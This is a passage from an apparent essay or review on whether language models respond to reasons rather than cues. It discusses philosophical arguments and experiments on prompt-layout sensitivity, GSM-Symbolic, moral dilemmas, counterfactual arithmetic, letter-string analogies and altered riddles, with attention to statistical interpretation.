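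Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease, and one of these required a number. The other 13 required a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to test the patient, and the remaining 12 specified when to act in three equivalent ways. The table applies these three ways to a model that estimates a 25% chance of kidney disease.

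| Act if the probability is above | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs | Consistent choice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A missed case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm | Don't act |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | A missed case is 4 times as bad | Act |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | A missed case is 9 times as bad | Act |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | A missed case is 19 times as bad | Act |

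In the second row, for example, taking the bet gains 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average, so a model that maximizes only points should take it.

Smolin and Wilder then represented the model's belief about each case by one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability of choosing to act rises with z:

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). For each question, the constants α and β determine how high z must be before the model usually acts and how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

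This worked well for the most capable models. The concordance index, which measures how often the predictions rank cases in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the model's stated numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers achieved together.

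Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the question described a bet than when it stated an equivalent threshold. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

These results are good evidence that capable models have something like a stable belief about a case, but not that the belief is well founded. A model that treated speaking first in Werewolf as a sign of guilt would do well on this test, because the same bad clue would push all 16 answers in the same direction. Its answers would be coherent but poorly founded, like Tim's beliefs when he thinks he is Superman.

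The results also don't show how long the belief lasts. The model answered each question separately, so its answers agreed because the same weights processed the same description each time, not because it remembered an earlier judgment.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different passages of reasoning about the same case and give several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before them. A model's estimates after one passage still helped to predict its estimates after another, but usually less well. So the belief seems to come partly from the weights and partly from what the model has just written.

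### Can only training change how a model thinks?

A belief could be stable and still not respond to reasons. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, suspect that this is true of language models. They argue that if models do think, they probably only associate one idea with another and never infer. They don't claim that models think, and their paper is a reply to Stoljar and Zhang, who deny it.

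An example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum illustrates the difference between association and inference. Someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and vomits. Afterwards, the smell of lutefisk makes her feel sick. Telling her that the portion she ate was poisoned doesn't help, because she now associates the smell with nausea. If she had merely inferred that lutefisk is bad for her, the news about the poison should have changed her mind.

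Mandelbaum holds that only *extinction* and *counterconditioning* change an association. In extinction, the associated things stop occurring together. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell will gradually stop if it keeps hearing the bell without getting food. In counterconditioning, one of the associated things is paired with something of the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues use this claim to test whether a transition between two thoughts is an association. It probably is if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it, and giving reasons can't.

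Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing a model's behaviour. The simplest is more pretraining. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would learn to follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then trained it on Wikipedia, where "sleep" appears many times without "furiously", it would become more likely to produce a word such as "peacefully" instead. They count this as extinction.

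They count fine-tuning with human ratings as counterconditioning because a low score discourages a behaviour as an unpleasant experience would, though they don't claim that the model feels anything. For example, a model trained on many internet forums may reply "that's a stupid question". Raters give this reply low scores, and the training algorithm makes it less likely.

Developers can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks the next token. Raising it might change the answer to "Where is Paris?" from "France" to "In France". Gottlieb and colleagues say that changing the temperature doesn't act directly on the link between the question and the answer. They compare it to an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever she does maths. The electrode would alter her thoughts whether they were inferences or associations, so we can't learn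 from its effect which they were.

They are probably right about settings. But the first two cases don't show that training acts only on associations. A teacher can drill a student in logic by marking her answers right or wrong, and the marks work as rewards and penalties. The student may still learn to infer. We would conclude that she had learned only associations if marks could change her answers but explanations never could. So the argument depends on whether explanations can change a model's answers when people chat with it.

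The test also assumes a clear division between association and inference, which Cameron Buckner doubts. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes that are stuck in sand and can't kick. The lions rely on similarity to past experiences, but they also interpret the same animal differently in different circumstances, and Buckner counts this as a basic form of inference. If he is right, a model could reason by association.

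### Giving a model an argument

Gottlieb and colleagues accept that chatting looks like giving a model reasons. They discuss a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks what goes with 4. A model that has never seen this exact list can answer 9, apparently because it has picked up the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this seems to be learning, and that it doesn't look much like associative learning. But they deny that it is a response to reasons, and their argument can be set out as follows:

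1. To change a model's thinking rationally, a prompt has to give it a motivating reason.
2. A consideration can be the model's motivating reason only if the model believes it.
3. A model's beliefs are stored in its weights.
4. Chatting doesn't change the weights.
5. So a model can't come to believe what a prompt tells it, and the prompt can't give it a motivating reason.

The fourth step is true of ordinary chatbots, but the third is the weak one. It may hold for lasting beliefs, such as a model's belief that Paris is in France, but people often act on considerations they hold in mind for only a few seconds. A driver who sees a child run into the road brakes because of the child, whether or not she remembers it the next day. Someone with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change his answer, even if he forgets the conversation within minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments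 as thoughts at the start of their paper, so they need a separate argument that a passing judgment can't supply a motivating reason.

There is also evidence that models form temporary representations while their weights stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) distinguishes a network's weights from its *activations*, the patterns of activity that arise as it processes an input. It discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the board position from the model's activations. The second program identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. There are far too many possible games for the weights to have stored the position in each one, so the network must have worked it out from the moves.

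Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that such states represent the world, but think it is an open question whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs require. Their evidence still shows that a model can register something new while its weights are frozen. Smolin and Wilder's experiment supports the same conclusion, because the models' estimates shifted with the passages they had just written, without any change in the weights.

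Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a prompt changes only the model's starting point, not how it gets from one thought to the next. A thermostat that switches the heating off when the room warms up hasn't changed its rule. On this view, a model that corrects itself when told that the veterinary report is about another fern was already disposed to do so.

But the same is true of people. Someone who infers from the wet pavement that it rained, and learns that a street cleaner has just passed, will usually withdraw the inference. She was disposed to do so before she heard about the street cleaner. If this disposition meant that her response to the news wasn't rational, hardly anyone would ever respond rationally to an argument during a conversation.

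Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether chatting might work rationally by directing the model's attention. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they hold that we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer looks only at certain parts of a CV. We would therefore have to know whether models infer before we could tell whether their attention was of the right kind. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the "attention" mechanism in language models as proof of rationality, since that mechanism is a calculation that shares its name with a mental ability. But the objection doesn't support their own claim that giving reasons never changes a model's thinking. For that, they need to show that chatting isn't rational, and the objection shows only that we can't tell whether it is.

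Mandelbaum's example suggests a better test than asking where beliefs are stored. The news about the poisoned lutefisk doesn't change the nausea, so an experimenter could check whether similar news changes a model's conclusion. In the reason variant, the experimenter would tell the model that the report is about a different fern. In the cue variant, the model would get an equally long message about who printed the report. If only the news about the fern changed the answer, that would be strong evidence against a purely associative account. If any confident message changed it, the model might just be yielding to pressure.

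One part of their argument still holds. A person who changes her mind usually still thinks differently the next day, but a model that a user has corrected may repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless the product saves notes from earlier chats or the developers retrain it. So it may be reasonable to ask a model to reconsider during a conversation, but unreasonable to expect it to remember in the next one that it did.

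### Giving one's word

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doubts that models can take part in this kind of exchange. He argues that they can't make assertions in a demanding sense, which requires passing on knowledge by giving your word as part of a joint inquiry. He allows that a model's output can still inform us, perhaps as a reliable clock or an animal's call does.

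Almotahari follows Paul Grice in thinking that good conversation is cooperative. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect ought to return it, since otherwise she would be taking unfair advantage. If you walk away while a friend is in the middle of a sentence, you owe him an explanation or an apology, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, because if it had, you would have owed it some in return. If models are incapable of discursive respect, they can't be cooperative speakers and so can't make assertions.

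Another explanation for why we may close the tab is Almotahari's suggestion that we don't owe models respect because a slight can't harm them, whereas it can make a person feel small. But his definition of discursive respect doesn't include being open to harm. A model could be disposed to work out what a traveller wants to know and answer her accurately and relevantly, and she might still owe it nothing because closing the tab doesn't harm it.

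He answers that anything that plays the role of discursive respect must create an obligation to return it, so a disposition that creates none is something else. This makes the obligation part of what he means by respect. The conclusion may then be true, but it is about the moral standing of models, not how well they take a person's goals into account.

His treatment of children raises a similar difficulty. He accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none in return, because the adult is more like a caretaker than a partner. He says that these exchanges aren't cooperative conversations in Grice's sense. He could say the same about chats with models, but the argument was supposed to prove that.

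He also compares people who feel they ought to be polite to chatbots with players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real. The comparison is plausible, but it suggests that our feelings about how to treat machines are an unreliable guide to what we owe them. The sense that closing a tab is harmless may be more reliable, but it is weak evidence about what models can do.

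Even if Almotahari is right about assertion, a model can still offer reasons that don't depend on its word. The customer who was refused a refund doesn't have to trust the model's claim that she bought the shoes 45 days ago, because she can check her receipt and read the policy. If both support the refusal, it was justified, whether or not the model refused because of the date.

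## Do answers stay the same when only irrelevant features change?

Experimenters measure a model's cue rate with an *invariance test*. They keep the reasons fixed, change only the wording, layout, names or order of the options, and count how many answers change.

### Telling an effect from noise

Some answers will change through random sampling alone. Suppose the shop's model approves a certain kind of refund in 90% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If an experimenter ran many such cases once in the original wording and once in a new one, and 18% of the answers changed, she would have no evidence that the wording mattered.

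To find out, she has to run both versions many times and compare how often the model approves the refund. If the new wording lowers the approval rate from 90% to 60%, it has a systematic effect of 30 percentage points. A single run of each version will then produce different decisions 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6).

She could instead turn off random sampling, so that any change in the answer must come from the change in the prompt. But if the model gives one answer a probability of 51% and the other 49%, a stray comma could change its answer. A cue that changes the answer in such close cases may have little effect on clear ones. She should also compare the answers question by question, because a model can score 80% with two different layouts and get different questions wrong each time.

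### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested whether a prompt's layout affects accuracy. Their prompts differed only in features such as capitalization, spacing, the numbering of options, and whether a colon or a line break followed the word "Passage". For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the *spread*, a model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

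The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The spread reached 76 points on one task for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had large spreads too. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The best of ten layouts will score higher than the worst even if none is really better, so a small gap between them is little evidence that layout matters. With 1,000 questions, luck alone could produce an average gap of up to about 5 points, but not one of 76. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the bad layouts weren't simply hard to read.

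These models are now old, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite research from 2025 and 2026 that still finds large effects from changes as small as a different separator. They say the effect doesn't seem to depend on a model's family or size.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates, filled each template with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Strictly, only the new names test whether answers stay the same, because new numbers change the correct answer, but not the method of reaching it.

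Accuracy stayed close to the original when only the names changed and fell further when the numbers changed. When both changed, accuracy fell from 53% to 41.4% for the small model Phi-2, but only from 95% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

They were also struck by how much scores varied among the 50 versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, which they thought wouldn't happen with a pupil who understood the maths. But the model was right about 79% of the time, and any solver with that success rate will get different scores on different sets of 100 questions. The expected standard deviation is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or 4.1 points, and they reported only 3.0. So the variation isn't evidence of any weakness beyond the model's getting about 21% of the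 questions wrong.

The drop in accuracy is open to question too. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that Mirzadeh's team had treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when it is an estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

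Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models with a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others:

logit P(correct) = uₜ + β × V

Here uₜ is the baseline for template t, and V is 1 for a new version of the problem and 0 for the original. The coefficient β measures the effect of using a new version, and it differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and controlling for this removed the significance in half of those 8. Some of the apparent failure to reason may therefore have been trouble with arithmetic. However, with only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

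### A clause about small kiwis

These objections don't affect the most famous result in *GSM-Symbolic*, which comes from adding an irrelevant clause to math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

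| Model | Accuracy with new names and numbers | Accuracy with an extra clause as well |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Models that had done well on the ordinary problems still did poorly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause.

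*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the added clauses were irrelevant. Mirzadeh's team had not released their problems, so for this replication Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered them, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In one, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his points total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant, such as one in which some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On the questions with those clauses, the models' accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

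This is good evidence that newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, but weaker evidence that the original result was an artefact, because GPT-5.5 may have removed the clauses that language models have trouble ignoring. The second auditor, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only modestly better than chance. Still, the drop was negligible whichever of them did the filtering.

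The models that subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185 were wrong, because small kiwis still count toward Oliver's total. The best response would be 190, perhaps with a note about the small ones. The subtraction has some justification, though, because Grice's cooperative speaker doesn't mention irrelevant facts, so a listener may reasonably look for a use for each fact mentioned.

### Labels and order in moral dilemmas

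Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran invariance tests on dilemmas that people disagree about, unlike maths problems, where the experimenter knows the right answer. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose who dies. In one, the car can either hit three elderly people crossing on a red signal or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy in the car.

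An earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto used such choices to infer what models value. Oh and Demberg found that the order of its options was unbalanced. In dilemmas between pets and humans, the first option saved the pets about three quarters of the time, so a model that always picked the first option would have seemed to prefer pets.

Oh and Demberg balanced the options and presented each dilemma in 16 ways. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested this way.

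| Change to the original prompt | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| New separators or a differently phrased instruction to reply in one word | about 11% |
| The two options in the opposite order | 19% |
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 20% |
| Labels swapped, so that "Case 2" comes first | 37% |

The model sampled its answers at random, so it might have changed some of them even if the prompt had stayed the same, and these figures don't show how often. The 11% in the first row may be mostly noise. A model that gave its preferred answer 94% of the time would give different answers on two runs of the same prompt about 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). The larger figures probably reflect a real effect of order and labels.

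Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Even with an identical prompt, 16 runs would all produce the preferred answer only about 37% of the time (0.94¹⁶) if the model had a 94% chance of giving that answer on every dilemma.

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that current models can't do complex moral reasoning seems too strong for this model. When the reasons on each side are nearly equal, a label can decide the choice without overriding any of them. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, where most people would say the reasons are clearest. When one of the two options killed nobody, the model chose it 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters.

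### Noticing what matters

A model could give the same answer every time because it always overlooks the same morally important fact, much as Tony never sees your pain as a reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such facts. Six models and members of the public were asked which features of a case mattered morally, how much and why. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model.

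In the first experiment, which used 12 published cases, four of the six models picked out the relevant features better than the public did. GPT-4o did best. Its estimated advantage implies that raters would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time. The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Three models did worse than the public on these cases. Raters would prefer the answers of the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 41% of the time. The other three models and professional philosophers were about level with the public.

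This suggests that the models were worse at recognising moral reasons when nobody had pointed them out. But the comparison favoured the humans, because Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer. The two experiments also used different cases, so the irrelevant details may not explain the change. An invariance test would present the same case with and without those details. If the raters saw no difference between philosophers' answers and everyone else's, they may not have been very sensitive to the quality of moral reasoning.

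Most research on models' moral judgment doesn't test whether they can tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that almost all used cases that already highlighted the relevant features. Only one gave models a raw stream of information to sort through. Of the 69 evaluations, 41% checked whether judgments were consistent across similar or repeated cases.

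### How much inconsistency is too much?

An agent can be moderately responsive to reasons, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, even if irrelevant cues sometimes change its answers. Suppose a juror is slightly more inclined to believe witnesses with pleasant voices, but changes her verdict when the defendant's alibi is disproved. The voices shouldn't influence her, but she still recognises evidence in an understandable pattern and acts on it. A model may also be moderately responsive even if the order of the options sometimes affects its answers to close questions.

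Sometimes, though, an irrelevant cue determines almost every answer. Oh and Demberg also gave the small model LLaMA-2-7B the easy choices in which one option killed nobody, with an instruction never to begin a reply with "I". When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", it answered "(B)" 99.9% of the time, regardless of who would die, so it was right about half the time. With the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", it was right 97.5% of the time. So it could recognise the reason not to kill anyone, but not with the letter labels, where it doesn't count as even weakly responsive on this evidence.

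There is no exact rate of following irrelevant cues at which a model stops being moderately responsive to reasons. It matters more which reasons the cue can override. An experimenter can test this by having the cue favor one option and the reason favor the other, as in the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, and then gradually strengthening the reason. If an option's label changes the model's choice only when the options are about equally good, the label is a tiebreaker. If the model still follows the label when that means choosing an option that kills five people over one that kills nobody, it isn't responding to the reasons.

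The experimenter also has to check that the new wording leaves the reasons unchanged before counting a changed answer as a failure. One of Oh and Demberg's variants asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which is arguably a different question. Even a real difference in what the user wants may be relevant to only part of the reply. If a customer writes to a shop in Spanish, that is a good reason for the model to answer in Spanish, but not to refuse her refund.

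## Do answers change when the rules of a familiar task change?

A model that has memorised the answer to a well-known question can pass an invariance test, because the memorised answer is still correct when the question is reworded. Experimenters can catch such a model with a *counterfactual task variant*, a familiar task with one rule or fact changed so that the familiar answer is wrong but the same skill still solves it. *GSM-Symbolic* changed names and numbers but no rules.

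### An addition in base 9

We normally write numbers in base 10, which has ten digits and columns worth 1, 10, 100 and so on. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its columns are worth 1, 9, 81 and so on. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. That fills the column in base 9, so we write 0 and carry 1.
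2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, which gives 100.

We can check this by converting to base 10. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9.

A model that still adds in base 10 will answer 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9. Someone who understands why we carry in base 10 needs to learn only that we now carry at nine. Some sums are useless as tests, such as 23 + 14, which is 37 in both bases, so a model could get it right by still adding in base 10.

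### Eleven altered tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks in this way and tested four models on them. Besides arithmetic, the tasks included playing chords on a retuned guitar and recalling melodies in a different key. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Score with the usual rule | Score with the changed rule | Comprehension check |
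|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Locating three objects from compass directions | The directions are rotated by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
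| Completing a set in the card game SET | The numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

The comprehension check is an easy question that a model should get right only if it has registered the new rule. For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues asked for the next number after a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 always answered the chess question correctly, but then judged the openings barely better than chance. It seems to have recognised the new rule but been unable to apply it. However, naming the starting squares is much easier than following the pieces through four moves, so passing the check shows only a shallow understanding.

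The altered tasks may also have been harder. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than the same sums in base 10. But difficulty is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 (60%) than in base 9 (39%), or higher in base 16 (74%) than in base 11 (57%). Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so GPT-4's training data probably included many more examples of them.

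Worked examples in the prompt helped a lot. With 16 of them, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, even though its weights hadn't changed. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on a familiar task usually did better on the altered one too. They conclude that the models had some general reasoning skill but relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

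*Executable Counterfactuals* argues against calling these tasks "counterfactual", because the prompt states the new rule and the model only has to apply it. A strict counterfactual question also requires working out a hidden fact. Suppose a seven-mile taxi ride cost £18, at £2 a mile plus a booking fee. To find the price of a five-mile ride, you first work out that the fee was £4, then add it to £10 to get £14. On maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a stated change and 68.6% when it also had to infer something hidden. A version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 60.7%. So a model that can follow an altered rule may still have trouble working out what else the alteration affects.

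### The dispute over letter strings

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters. In the harder ones, the string to be changed also looked different from the example, for instance because it ran backwards.

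GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, and mostly the same kinds of puzzle were difficult for both. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model could reason by analogy without having been trained on such puzzles.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting and tested it with a shuffled alphabet, where it did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle.

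Suppose e and m have swapped places in the alphabet. If f g h i changes to f g h j, then i j k l should change to i j k e, because e now follows l. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. One that copies the new last letter will answer i j k j.

People solved 75% of the simple puzzles across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled letters and even worse with symbols. Yet GPT-4 almost always passed the comprehension checks, in which it had to give the letter before or after a given one.

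Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models had failed at counting, not at analogy. They argued that a solver working in an unfamiliar alphabet has to find each letter's position in the list, which language models do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs. In one puzzle, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote code that found v at position 15 and m at position 17, inferred a step of two, and correctly answered k w b t.

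GPT-4 did about as well as people when it ran code. Without code, it got 21.7% right, and the version that could run code got 22.5% when told not to, so the code very likely caused the improvement. Letting GPT-4 think step by step also helped, but it still did worse than people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

In a preprint of the reply, Webb and colleagues (2024) also tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same results, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised the published puzzles. But even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that required replacing an out-of-place letter, although 16 of its answers fitted some other rule.

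In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) deny that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver has to understand what "next" means in the given alphabet, but doesn't have to know that b is the sixth letter. They add that the inventors of letter-string puzzles didn't intend them to involve arithmetic.

Each side seems to have tested a different half of the task. Suppose the alphabet includes the runs z t n j and i c s e, and b f z t changes to b f z n. To work out what p d i c becomes, you have to notice that n follows t, and then find what follows c. The comprehension checks show that GPT-4 could do the second step. The 10.8% suggests that it couldn't reliably do the first. Noticing how two things are related is a large part of seeing an analogy, so it's odd to treat a failure to notice as a mere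 counting problem.

Still, Webb's experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the pattern and apply it to a new case once it had the positions. The result is for GPT-4 with its code tool, a different mechanism from GPT-4 answering at once. It is just as real, since people also need pencil and paper to solve some problems.

Counting is less likely to explain another failure that Lewis and Mitchell found. They used three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver has to spot a pattern and fill in the blank. GPT-4 got 81% right when the blank was in its usual place, the bottom right, but 48% when it could be anywhere. People got 72% and 77% right on the same two versions. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions, and replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its score. But Lewis and Mitchell prompted GPT-4 to give only the answer, while people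 could take time to work it out, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done if it had been able to write out intermediate steps.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Lewis and Mitchell report that the models in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), which also included children, did worse than people on altered puzzles too. The reasoning models in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scored between 83% and 91%, but on ordinary analogies, where even GPT-3 had looked impressive.

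### Riddles without a trick

In a classic riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so there is nothing to explain. This is a good design because the altered version is easier than the original, so a drop in score can't be due to added difficulty.

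Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave 100 adults six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over both versions, models and people did about equally well (68% and 66%), so an overall score would have hidden the difference. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least. About 91% of the models' errors on these riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

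Memory seems to be partly responsible. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

The comparison with people is not entirely clear, because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the human participants had no memorised answer to resist. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday". A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and test them on the altered ones some weeks later.

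None of the nine models wrote a reasoning trace before answering, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would have helped them notice the change. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) suggests that more thinking helps only partly. It tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, many of them trivially easy. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the stock solution. Prompts that asked for structured thinking improved the scores but didn't close the gap.

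Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will follow a new rule either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took two models trained by reinforcement learning and tested them on problems whose premises contradicted what they had memorised. They answered 41.2% and 36% correctly, compared with 74.8% and 64.2% on a set of ordinary problems. But the models are small, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading reasoning models.

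### What a lower score means

A model that does worse on an altered task may only be repeating answers, without grasping the reasons for them. It may also grasp the reasons only under familiar conditions, or have the right method but carry it out badly.

The last possibility relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what someone knows how to do, and *performance*, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A pianist who fumbles a piece with cold hands still knows how to play it. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suspect that people have the competence to cope with altered rules and may only need more time. If we allow this excuse for people, we should allow it for models too, provided we can test whether it applies. Otherwise, any failure could count as bad performance.

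The three explanations make different predictions about addition in base 9:

| Explanation | Typical wrong answer to 27 + 62 | Effect of help with adding digits | Score in rare bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grasp of the reasons | 89 | Little or none | As low as in common bases |
| Grasp limited to practised conditions | 89, mainly in rare bases | Little in rare bases | Much lower than in common bases |
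| Right method, badly executed | A near miss, such as 101 | The gap mostly closes | About the same as in common bases |

The most useful further test would do the laborious part of the task for the model without revealing the new rule. For example, an experimenter could give the model a tool that adds single digits, which would tell it that 7 + 2 is nine but leave it to decide whether to carry. Worked examples can't separate understanding from practice, because they both show the rule and give practice in applying it. GPT-4's improvement to 88.4% is therefore consistent with its having understood the rule but needed practice, and also with its having followed a method that the examples made more reliable.

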